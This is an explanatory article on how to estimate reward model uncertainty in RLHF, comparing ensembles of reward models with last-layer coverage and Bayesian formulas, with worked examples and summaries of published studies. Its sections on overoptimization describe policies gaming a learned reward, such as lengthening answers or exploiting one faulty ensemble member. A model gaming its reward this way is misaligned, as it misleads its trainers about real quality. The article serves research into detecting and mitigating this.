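# Estimating reward model uncertainty: last-layer embeddings compared with reward ensembles

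## What is a reward model unsure about, and why does it matter?

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses in place of a human judge. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for making a pretrained language model more helpful and less harmful. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model is trained to predict their choices. The language model, called the policy, is then trained to produce responses that score well. The reward model therefore scores far more text than people could read, after training on a limited sample of comparisons. Some of its scores are much less reliable than others, but a standard reward model outputs only the score. Methods for estimating reward model uncertainty add a second number that indicates how reliable each score is.

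### How a reward model works

Developers usually build a reward model out of a pretrained language model. They remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a reward head that outputs one number. Everything below the head is the backbone. Given a prompt x and a response y, the backbone computes a vector of d numbers, the last-layer embedding e(x, y). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, list typical sizes: d is 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. When the head is linear, the score is the dot product of a weight vector w with the embedding:

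r(x, y) = w · e(x, y)

Training may adjust the whole network, or it may leave the backbone frozen and adjust only the head.

The training data consist of prompts with two responses each and a record of which response a person preferred. Developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. To get from choices to scores, they assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two rewards:

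P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1, and equal rewards give 0.5. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all pairs, where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the other.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the user prefers that answer. To use invented numbers, suppose the embeddings have only two dimensions, the weights are w = (0.5, 1), the preferred answer's embedding is (2, 1) and the other's is (1, 0). The scores are then 2.0 and 0.5. Their difference of 1.5 gives a preference probability of about 0.82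 and a loss of about 0.20. If the user had preferred the Zuma answer, the loss would have been about 1.70, and training would have changed the weights much more. The difference in scores also equals w · (1, 1), where (1, 1) is the difference between the two embeddings. Fitting a linear reward head on a frozen backbone therefore amounts to logistic regression on embedding differences.

### Why only differences between rewards count

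Adding 10 to both scores in the example makes them 12.0 and 10.5, but the difference is still 1.5, so neither the probability nor the loss changes. The comparisons therefore cannot determine the overall level of the scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, a Google study of reward ensembles, point out that the constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. If r(x, y) fits the data, r(x, y) + C(x) fits them equally well for any function C. A score of 2.0 means nothing on its own, and scores for answers to different prompts cannot be meaningfully compared, unless something besides the loss has fixed the level.

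This causes problems when people compare the scores of several reward models. Two models could assign the same probability to every preference and still produce scores ten points apart, which would look like severe disagreement. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, warns that practitioners often overlook this and get inflated standard deviations. Eisenstein and colleagues remove the ambiguity by adding a small penalty on (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² to the training loss. The penalty pulls the two scores of each pair toward opposite sides of zero, so 2.0 and 0.5 would move toward 0.75 and −0.75, which keeps their difference the same. Researchers can also recentre the scores after training, for instance so that the starting policy's responses have an average score of zero.

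Comparisons can also leave some of a single reward model's weights undetermined. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons identify only the directions of the weight vector that affect reward differences. If an embedding coordinate has the same value for both responses in every training pair, the data carry no information about its weight.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish uncertainty due to chance, called aleatoric, from uncertainty due to ignorance, called epistemic. More data would reduce epistemic uncertainty but does not remove aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but they could look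 the word up in a dictionary, while they have no way to find out how the coin will land before the toss.

Preference data contain both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If two summaries are equally good, annotators will split between them, and collecting more votes won't remove that aleatoric uncertainty. If a reward model trained only on casual conversation has to score a legal argument, its score may be wrong for lack of relevant examples. This uncertainty is epistemic, and training on comparisons of legal arguments would help reduce it. The aleatoric part is large in practice. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) put typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75 percent in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

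A predicted probability cannot by itself show which kind is present. Imagine two reward models that fit the training data equally well. On one pair, both predict 0.5. On another, one predicts 0.9 and the other 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, and so is the total variance of the label, at 0.25. The standard decomposition splits that variance into two terms:

total variance = variance of p across plausible models + average of p(1 − p)

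The first term is the epistemic uncertainty and the second is the aleatoric uncertainty. The first pair has epistemic uncertainty of 0 and aleatoric uncertainty of 0.25, while the second has 0.16 and 0.09. More data would probably change the average prediction only for the second pair.

The usual Bradley-Terry setup treats the true reward of a response as a fixed number and the annotator's choice as random, with probability given by σ of the reward difference. Any uncertainty about the reward itself is therefore epistemic. *RewardUQ* adopts this assumption and contrasts it with an alternative in which the reward of each response is a random draw from a normal distribution. Averaging over those draws flattens the sigmoid toward 0.5. Reward models of that kind also output a variance, which describes noise in the judgments, not epistemic uncertainty, and can stay high however much data the model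 has seen.

The convention is a simplification, because what counts as noise depends on the model's inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that an extra input feature can make an apparently random outcome predictable. If annotators disagree because they want different things, a reward model with information about the annotator could predict some of what would otherwise count as label noise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also divide epistemic uncertainty into approximation uncertainty, which arises because finite data do not identify the best model of a given type, and model uncertainty, which arises because even the best model of that type may be wrong. Collecting more comparisons reduces only approximation uncertainty.

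### Why policy training makes the problem worse

After fitting the reward model, developers train the policy to maximize its average score, usually minus a penalty for differing from the starting policy. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler alternative that doesn't change the policy's weights. It draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

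Either procedure changes the responses that the reward model scores. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)*, a text on the theory of deep learning, classifies this as a form of covariate shift, in which a model's inputs come from a different distribution than its training data. Here, the optimized policy produces responses with styles, lengths or formats that were rare in the comparisons used to train the reward model.

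Optimization also shifts responses towards high scores, and a score can be high because the response is good or because the reward model has overrated it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the simplest case, where the learned score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high score then raises the true reward by only a fraction of the apparent gain, Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, only half of the apparent gain is real. The true reward still rises, so this kind of noise cannot explain why quality eventually falls. Gao and colleagues explain the fall by responses outside the training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data and the reward model learned to favour length, policy training would keep lengthening answers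 well past the point where length helps. They report that their optimized policies did write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor indicator of whether reward models will agree on responses from a policy trained against one of them. For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Among models of the same size, accuracy on held-out dialogue and Reddit-summary comparisons had a standard deviation below one percentage point. But the models ranked the trained policies' responses differently, and the disagreement tended to grow during policy training. The comparison data had left the scores of these responses largely undetermined.

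### Overoptimization and the gold reward model

Researchers use the term "overoptimization" when policy training goes so far that the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls. "Reward hacking" is a broader term, which *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking (2026)* applies to any behaviour that earns reward in a way the people in charge would not endorse. The paper uses "overoptimization" only for a measurable decline under a stronger evaluator.

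Measuring the decline with human judges would take a great many labels. Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by letting a large reward model stand in for people. Their gold reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimized policies against the proxies and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gold score with two formulas:

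best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly it erodes. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / 2β, and beyond twice that distance the policy is worse than it was at the start. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gains eroded more slowly. More data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did barely better than chance.

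Later experiments kept the same design but changed the models and labels. Coste and colleagues used openly available models, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. When they drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model instead of always favouring the higher gold score, 33.6 percent of the labels changed. These changes are aleatoric noise, present even though the true rewards are known exactly.

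Aouad and colleagues also measured how much additional data raise the peak of the gold curve. They found that the best attainable gain grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Without the constant they add when fitting it, this law implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 40 percent. The exact form of the law is less certain than the slow growth, because log M fits almost as well as its square root for the smallest proxy. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, but did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. Even so, the result suggests that collecting more of the same data is an expensive way to avoid overoptimization.

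The gold model is itself an imperfect stand-in for the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments measure only the gap between a proxy and its labels, not the gap between those labels and what people want. They add that reward models may resemble one another more than they do human judges, in which case the synthetic results might not transfer.

The KL penalty is the usual safeguard, but it measures distance from the starting policy, which is a poor guide to whether the reward model is right about a particular response. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it worked much like stopping training early. Eisenstein and colleagues add that a policy should move away from its starting point wherever the improvement is well supported. Identifying where it is well supported requires estimating epistemic uncertainty for each response, which researchers do in two main ways. Reward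 ensembles score the response with several reward models, or partly separate copies of one, and use the disagreement among the scores as the uncertainty. Last-layer methods use a single reward model and measure how well its training data cover the new response's embedding, using a coverage matrix that summarizes the training embeddings.

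## How do several reward models reveal uncertainty by disagreeing?

The K members of a reward ensemble learn from the same kind of preference comparisons but end training with different weights. They tend to give similar scores to a response that resembles the training data, because the comparisons tightly constrain those scores. On an unfamiliar response their scores may differ widely, and the spread indicates how weakly the comparisons constrain the score.

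### From K scores to a mean and a variance

Coste and colleagues follow a typical recipe. They first fine-tune a pretrained language model on 10,000 demonstrations of instruction following. They then add a reward head with random weights and train the network on preference data, repeating these two steps with different random seeds to get five reward models. The data and settings stay the same, but each seed gives the head different starting weights and puts the comparisons in a different order.

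All K models then score each new response, and two formulas summarize the scores:

mean: r̄(x, y) = (1/K) Σ rₖ(x, y)

variance: s²(x, y) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (rₖ(x, y) − r̄(x, y))²

The mean of the K scores replaces the single model's reward, and their variance or standard deviation is the uncertainty estimate. Dividing by K − 1 instead of K when computing the variance corrects for estimating the mean from the same scores.

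In this example with invented scores, three reward models score two responses to the same prompt. The last column shows the result of applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference between the scores.

| | Response A | Response B | B minus A | Probability of preferring B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Model 2 | 1.1 | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| Model 3 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
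| Mean | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 1.17 | 1.33 | 0.07 |

Response B has the higher mean, and a developer who had trained only Model 1 would choose it. But the models disagree much more about B (standard deviation 1.08) than about A (0.1). A cautious developer might prefer A, depending on how heavily they penalize variance. A later section compares rules for weighing the mean against the variance.

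### Deep ensembles and early preference learning

Researchers had long combined several neural networks to get more accurate predictions. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) showed that these ensembles also give useful uncertainty estimates. They trained each network independently on the whole dataset, from random starting weights and with the data in random order, and recommended five networks as a default. The ensembles' uncertainty estimates were as good as or better than those of Bayesian neural networks, the main alternative, which learn a probability distribution over their weights and require substantial changes to training.

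An ensemble has a weaker theoretical basis. Its members are the K solutions that training reached, and nothing guarantees that they represent the full range of reward functions consistent with the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues themselves say it is not obvious when or why an ensemble should produce good uncertainty estimates.

They also warn against using the variance of point predictions alone. When the target is a number, each of their networks outputs a variance along with its prediction, and the total variance is the average of those variances plus the variance of the predictions. On a toy problem with 20 training points, the full method gave better uncertainty estimates than the variance of the predictions alone, which is all that a standard reward ensemble computes. The warning matters less for reward models, because the variance that each network outputs describes noise in the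 target, and the Bradley-Terry probability already accounts for noise in people's choices.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by having people compare short video clips of the agents' behaviour. They trained an ensemble of three reward models on these comparisons, rewarded the agent with the average of the models' predictions, and used the models' disagreement to choose which clips people would compare next. They call this use of disagreement a crude approximation, and on some tasks it worked less well than choosing clips at random.

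### Where the disagreement comes from

When networks start from entirely random weights, different seeds are usually enough to make them disagree. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues relied on random starting weights and random data order alone. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that starting networks from different seeds also produced a diverse set of reward functions in reward models that learn from comparisons of recorded behaviour.

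Reward models for language are different, because they normally start from a pretrained language model. For a model with 7 billion parameters and embeddings of 4,096 dimensions, a linear reward head adds only about 4,000 random weights. Every other weight starts at the same value in every ensemble member, though these weights can diverge during training because developers usually fine-tune the whole network.

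Resampling the data is another way to make members differ. In a standard bootstrap, each member trains on N comparisons drawn with replacement from the original N. A given comparison appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 63 percent when N is large, so each member misses more than a third of the data, which tends to make it worse. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling hurt their ensembles, and Coste and colleagues give every member all the data for the same reason.

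Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested a stronger form of resampling on reward models for summaries. For each ensemble member, they dropped about half of the comparisons at random and doubled the weight of the rest. The uncertainty estimates were slightly better on average than those without resampling, but the difference was not statistically significant.

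Developers can also use the training loss to preserve diversity. *RewardUQ* trains ensembles of small reward heads on a shared backbone, with a loss that penalizes the squared distance between each head's weights and their random starting values. The training comparisons determine some combinations of weights but not others. A more common penalty, which pulls all weights toward zero, would make the heads agree on the undetermined combinations without evidence from the data. Pulling each head toward its own starting values keeps those combinations different across heads, so the heads disagree about responses that depend on features the data give little information about, as an uncertainty estimate requires.

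Pretraining is the strongest source of diversity that researchers have tested directly. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of a given size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text they learned from. The researchers fine-tuned each one five times to produce the 25 reward models per task described earlier. This let them compare reward models that shared a pretraining run with those that didn't.

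In one test, two reward models each picked the best of 64 candidate summaries. Two models picking at random would agree less than 2 percent of the time. At the largest size, models from the same pretraining run agreed 43 percent of the time, and models from different runs agreed 26 percent of the time. At the smallest size, the figures were 59 and 30 percent. Fine-tuning seeds therefore made more difference in the larger models, though sharing a pretraining run still increased agreement considerably.

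The scores of the chosen summaries show the same pattern. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run but with different fine-tuning seeds gave those summaries 2.63 on average, and models from other pretraining runs gave them 2.35. Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore produced an average gap of 0.25, less than half the 0.53 gap between pretraining runs.

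Gleave and Irving had already suspected that members fine-tuned from a single language model would be too similar. They describe a trade-off in which fine-tuning needs relatively few comparisons because members stay close to the pretrained model and use what it has learned, but this also keeps the members close to each other. If the pretrained model's representation makes length easy to detect and factual accuracy hard to detect, all the members are likely to rely on length.

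Suppose each reward model's error is the sum of a part that all members of the ensemble share and an independent part of its own. The shared part moves every score by the same amount, so it cancels when the variance formula subtracts the mean. If the shared part has a variance of 0.8 and the individual part 0.2, the ensemble variance will average 0.2, even with a thousand members, while each model's actual error variance is 1.0. Training members from separate pretraining runs can turn some of the shared error into individual error, which the ensemble can detect, but this requires several pretrained models instead of the usual one.

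### Centring the scores

The ensemble variance is meaningful only if all the models measure reward from the same zero point, which comparisons do not determine. If Model 2 in the example gave every response 5 more points, A would score 6.1 and B would score 5.4, so Model 2 would still score A 0.7 higher. The mean scores would become 2.67 for A and 3.27 for B, and B would still lead by 0.6.

The variances, however, would rise from 0.01 to 8.84 for A and from 1.17 to 3.50 for B, so A, on which the models had almost agreed, would now look more uncertain than B. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that medians and minimums also become meaningless when the models have different zero points. B originally has the lower minimum, 0.4 against 0.9. After the shift, Model 2's score is never the lowest, and A has the lower minimum, 0.9 against 1.9.

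Centring each model's scores before comparing them fixes this. Eisenstein and colleagues do so during training, using the penalty described earlier with a weight of 0.01. A small weight is enough because shifting both scores in a pair by the same amount leaves the preference loss unchanged. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the penalty also discourages offsets that vary from prompt to prompt. Subtracting a model's overall average after training would remove only an offset common to all prompts.

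Christiano and colleagues instead normalized each model's output before averaging. Normalization commonly fixes both the average and the spread of the scores, but the comparisons carry information about the spread. Doubling all of Model 1's scores, for example, would raise its predicted probability that B is preferred from 0.82 to 0.95. Giving every model the same spread therefore discards some information about how confident each model's predictions are.

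Centring also requires a choice of reference responses, which affects the variance. Subtracting each model's average score for A and B from its scores gives both responses the same variance, 0.33. This leaves only the models' disagreement about the difference between A and B, split equally between the two. With a broad set of reference responses, B's variance can again exceed A's. A single response's variance therefore always measures uncertainty about how much better or worse it is than some reference.

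The variance can also be computed from the predicted preferences instead of the rewards. Gleave and Irving do this, and Christiano and colleagues also looked for disagreement about which clip a person would prefer. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change its predicted probabilities, which are 0.82, 0.33 and 0.73 for the three models in the example. The variance of these probabilities estimates the epistemic term in the decomposition of label uncertainty given earlier. But this variance describes a pair of responses, so using it for a single response requires choosing something to compare that response with. It also shrinks when the probabilities are extreme. Two models that put B ahead by 5 and 10 points predict probabilities of 0.993 and 0.99995, so the variance is close to zero even though their margins differ by 5 points.

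None of this is necessary for reward models trained on ratings of individual responses, such as labels for factual accuracy. Those labels fix the level of the scores, and Eisenstein and colleagues combine such models without adjustment.

### How noisy the variance is

Even with well-centred scores, a variance computed from a handful of models is imprecise. It estimates the variance across all the reward models that the same training procedure could have produced, and K models are a small sample of them. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the relative error of the estimate is √(2/(K − 1)), which is 100 percent for three models, 71 percent for five and 47 percent for ten. Reducing it to 10 percent would take 201 models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to argue for simple ways of combining scores.

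With three models, the variance estimate is below a tenth of the true value for about one response in ten, and more than twice the true value for about one in seven. With five models, fewer than one response in fifty gets an estimate below a tenth of the true value. These errors also make comparisons between responses unreliable. If two responses have the same true variance and their scores vary independently, an ensemble of three will give one of them at least nine times the estimated variance of the other about one time in five. A gap as large as the 117-fold one between A and B would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time, so it probably reflects a real difference. The standard deviation has roughly half the relative error of the variance, but it ranks the responses in the same order.

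Larger ensembles help less than the formula might suggest. Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as correct. They then trained ensembles of up to 42 members on labels drawn from those probabilities for part of the data. For each pair of summaries, they compared the ensemble's variance with its actual error. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42.

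The sampling error given by the formula fell from 100 percent to 22 percent over that range, yet the variance still predicted the ensemble's error only weakly. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to be the main problem. Gleave and Irving extrapolate from the upward trend to suggest that ensembles of thousands might be good enough. But if the members' similarity is to blame, adding more members of the same kind can only give a more precise measurement of the part of their error that differs between them.

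Small ensembles can still be useful. When Coste and colleagues used ensembles of different sizes to select responses or train policies, the results improved noticeably from three members to four, but in most cases hardly changed from four to five. One possible reason is that policy training uses the scores of many responses, so errors in individual variance estimates may partly cancel out.

### A more accurate reward

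Averaging the ensemble's scores also makes the reward estimate more accurate. With K models, it divides the variance of the individual errors by K but doesn't change the shared error. With the earlier variances of 0.8 for shared error and 0.2 for individual error, averaging five models reduces the total error variance from 1.0 to 0.84. If both variances were 0.5, the total would fall to 0.6. More diverse members therefore make the mean more accurate and the variance between their scores more informative.

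Eisenstein and colleagues report results that fit this account. They used 3-billion-parameter reward models to select the best of several responses, then used a larger reward model to measure how often the selected response beat one from the starting policy.

| Reward used for selection | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
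| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

These gains come from the mean alone. At this size, subtracting the standard deviation to penalize disagreement gave slightly lower win rates on both tasks. The larger reward model learned from the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may share some of their errors and overstate the gains. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a separate language model as the judge. Single reward models again did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks, but the advantage of different pretraining runs was significant only for summaries.

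Averaging does not stop a policy from exploiting a single faulty member of the ensemble. Coste and colleagues observed this kind of overoptimization when they selected responses by the mean of reward models trained on noisy labels. If one model in five overrates a certain kind of response by 10 points and the others score it correctly, the mean still overrates it by 2, and a policy can gain those 2 points by producing more such responses. The sample variance of the five scores would be 20, so their disagreement reveals the error.

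## How can uncertainty be read from the last layer of a single reward model?

When the reward head is linear and the backbone stays fixed, a formula can provide much of the uncertainty information an ensemble would, using only one model. The head has only d weights, and there is a long-established statistical method for calculating how precisely a dataset determines them. Last-layer methods apply that calculation to a new response's embedding. The uncertainty is low if many training embeddings share the new embedding's direction, and high if few do.

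In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) argue for concentrating on the last layer. The backbone learned its representation from a huge amount of text, so it should remain useful well beyond the preference data. The reward head learned only from the preference data, so it is the part most likely to fail on unfamiliar responses. They cite image and text experiments in which retraining only a network's last layer on better data corrected many of its errors, which suggests that the representation already contained the necessary information. The argument does not cover errors in the backbone, which a later section discusses.

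### The calculation

The method of Zhang and colleagues works on any reward model with a linear head, after training has finished:

1. Run both responses of every training pair through the reward model and save their last-layer embeddings.
2. For each embedding e, compute the outer product eeᵀ, a d-by-d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th coordinates of e. Add up all these matrices.
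3. Add λ, a small positive number, to each diagonal entry. The result is the coverage matrix M.
4. Invert M once and store the inverse.
5. For each new response, compute the uncertainty U from its embedding.

In symbols, with the sum running over all training responses:

M = λI + Σ e(x, y) e(x, y)ᵀ

U(x, y) = b √( e(x, y)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(x, y) )

Here, I is the identity matrix, and adding λI guarantees that M has an inverse. The multiplier b converts the result into units of reward. Estimating the uncertainty of a new response takes very little extra computation, because the reward model already produces the embedding.

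The formula does not use the labels. If annotators had made the opposite choice in every pair, the same embeddings would give the same M. U therefore measures how much relevant data the model was trained on, whether or not the data were consistent.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the embeddings have two coordinates, λ is 1, and the training data contain 99 embeddings equal to (1, 0) and 3 equal to (0, 1). Each (1, 0) adds 1 to the top-left entry of M, and each (0, 1) adds 1 to the bottom-right entry. With λ included, M has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let b be 1 and the head weights be (0.5, 0.8), and consider two new responses to the same prompt:

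| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Reward | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Uncertainty | √(4/100) = 0.2 | √(4/4) = 1.0 |
| Reward minus uncertainty | 0.8 | 0.6 |

B has the higher reward, but that reward depends entirely on the second weight, and only three training embeddings give information about that weight. Subtracting the uncertainty puts A ahead. If the training data had contained 12 more embeddings at (0, 1), the second diagonal entry would be 16, B's uncertainty would fall to 0.5, and B would lead again with a lower bound of 1.1. When λ is small compared with the data's contribution in a direction, quadrupling the data in that direction halves the uncertainty.

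Real coverage matrices have nonzero off-diagonal entries because embedding coordinates tend to vary together, and the inverse takes this into account. Suppose one coordinate tracks length, the other tracks formality, and all 100 training embeddings equal (1, 1), so long answers were always formal. A new embedding of (1, 1) gets an uncertainty of 0.10, while (1, −1), for a long but informal answer, gets 1.41. Neither coordinate has an unusual size on its own, but length and formality never varied separately in the training data, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed to a high score.

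### A confidence bound from bandit problems

The formula comes from research on contextual bandits, problems in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options described by feature vectors and observes only the chosen option's reward. A typical example is choosing which news article to show each visitor to a website. To decide whether an option is worth trying, the algorithm needs a measure of how wrong its reward estimate could be.

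In the simplest version, the expected reward of an option with features e is w* · e, where w* is an unknown weight vector. The algorithm estimates the weights as ŵ, so its prediction is wrong by e · (ŵ − w*). A form of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality splits this error into two factors:

|e · (ŵ − w*)| ≤ √( (ŵ − w*)ᵀ M (ŵ − w*) ) × √( eᵀ M⁻¹ e )

The first factor measures the overall error in the weights and is the same for every option. Theorists prove that it stays below some number b with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. Replacing this factor with b gives the formula for U. Bandit algorithms usually add U to the estimated reward, because they learn about an uncertain option by trying it. A developer who wants to avoid overrated responses subtracts U instead.

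*Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to neural networks by using the last hidden layer as the feature vector. On three small classification datasets turned into bandit problems, its algorithm lost less reward than one that estimated uncertainty over all the network's weights. The comparison somewhat favoured the last layer, because the other algorithm's full matrix was too large to compute and the experiments used only its diagonal.

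Learned features complicate the proof, since the true reward may not be a linear function of them. Xu and colleagues show that it equals w* · e plus a leftover term that depends on the input. Their proof relies on the neural tangent kernel, a theory of very wide networks. In such networks, each weight moves so little during training that the output changes almost linearly with the weights. The kernel is a matrix of how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. If it is positive definite, the network can fit any set of rewards for those inputs. Their strongest guarantee requires a network width of at least the cube of the number of rounds, which is over 3 trillion for the 15,000 rounds in their experiments, but they used a width of 2,000.

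Bandit algorithms observe rewards, whereas reward models learn from comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work out the bound for comparisons directly. They assume fixed embeddings and a true reward that is exactly linear in them. Let z be the difference between the two embeddings in a training pair. With n pairs, they show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

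√( (ŵ − w*)ᵀ Σ_D (ŵ − w*) ) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

where Σ_D is the average of zzᵀ over the training pairs and C is a constant. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons and grows with the square root of the embedding dimension. If the comparisons never vary in some direction, Σ_D is zero there, and the inequality allows an error of any size in that direction.

### The theorem behind the reward model formula

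Zhang and colleagues combine the neural bandit argument with Bradley-Terry preferences. Their Theorem 3.1 states that, with probability 1 − δ, the gap between the true reward r* and the learned reward r satisfies

|r*(x, y) − r(x, y)| ≤ b √( e(x, y)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(x, y) ) + constant

The value of b depends on the preference data and grows as δ shrinks. The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network with a positive definite neural tangent kernel. Zhang and colleagues defend these assumptions by citing earlier work that extended the kernel theory to transformers and used it successfully to study language model fine-tuning. This support is indirect, since real reward models have finite width and fine-tuning can change their embeddings substantially.

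U is the first term on the right. Zhang and colleagues drop the constant because it is the same for every response and does not affect which response has the larger bound. But the constant is only an upper bound on the leftover term found by Xu and colleagues, and that term differs between responses. If the leftover term is large compared with U, a response with a low U may still have a badly wrong reward. The interval given by the reward plus or minus U may also be too narrow.

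Infinite width does not by itself make the leftover term disappear. In the bounds that Xu and colleagues prove, a wider network's weights need to change less, but its gradients grow in proportion, so the two effects cancel. Xu and colleagues limit how much the term varies between inputs by making a separate assumption about those gradients. Theorem 3.1 does not include that assumption.

### The formula as a Bayesian reward head

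A Bayesian argument leads to a similar formula without assuming infinitely wide networks. In the version *RewardUQ* describes, the backbone is frozen and only a linear head learns from the comparisons. Each of the head's weights starts with a normal prior distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1/λ, which describes what values are plausible before seeing any data.

The comparisons then rule out weights that predict people's choices badly, leaving a posterior distribution over the weights that remain plausible. This distribution has no simple formula, because the Bradley-Terry model passes rewards through a sigmoid. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. Finding the peak amounts to ordinary reward model training with a penalty on large weights. The curvature is the matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian, of the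 training loss plus the penalty:

H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) zzᵀ

The sum runs over training pairs, z is again the embedding difference, and p is the predicted probability that a person prefers the first response. A sharply curved peak means that even a small change in the weights would fit the data much worse, so the data determine the weights precisely. The approximate posterior has covariance matrix H⁻¹, and the standard deviation of the reward is

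u(x, y) = √( e(x, y)ᵀ H⁻¹ e(x, y) )

The last-layer uncertainty estimate equals the spread of scores across an ensemble of infinitely many linear heads drawn from the approximate posterior. It therefore avoids the sampling noise of a small ensemble, but it still depends on the frozen embeddings and the choice of prior.

The factor p(1 − p), which appeared earlier as the aleatoric uncertainty of a label, determines how much information each comparison adds to H about the weights. It is largest, at 0.25, when the model gives both responses an equal chance of being preferred, and falls to about 0.01 when the model gives one response a 99 percent chance. If a person then chooses that response, somewhat larger or smaller weights would predict the choice almost equally well, so the comparison narrows down the weights very little.

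### Single embeddings or embedding differences?

The bandit formula of Zhang and colleagues and the Bayesian formula look alike, but they use different matrices. M sums the outer products of individual embeddings, whereas H sums those of embedding differences. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences, so the same quantity can appear well determined by the data under one matrix and poorly determined under the other.

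Suppose the training data contain 100 pairs, and in every pair the embeddings are (3, 1) and (3, 0). Their difference is always (0, 1), so no comparison reveals anything about the first weight. With λ = 1, b = 1 and the factors p(1 − p) left out for simplicity, the uncertainty about each weight is:

| | From single embeddings (M) | From differences (H) |
|---|---|---|
| First weight, never compared | 0.03 | 1.00 |
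| Second weight, compared 100 times | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The uncertainty from H for the first weight is 1, the same as under the prior alone. M gives 0.03, which makes the first weight appear about four times as well determined as the second. The first coordinate was large in every training response, which counts as coverage under M even though that coordinate cancelled out of every comparison.

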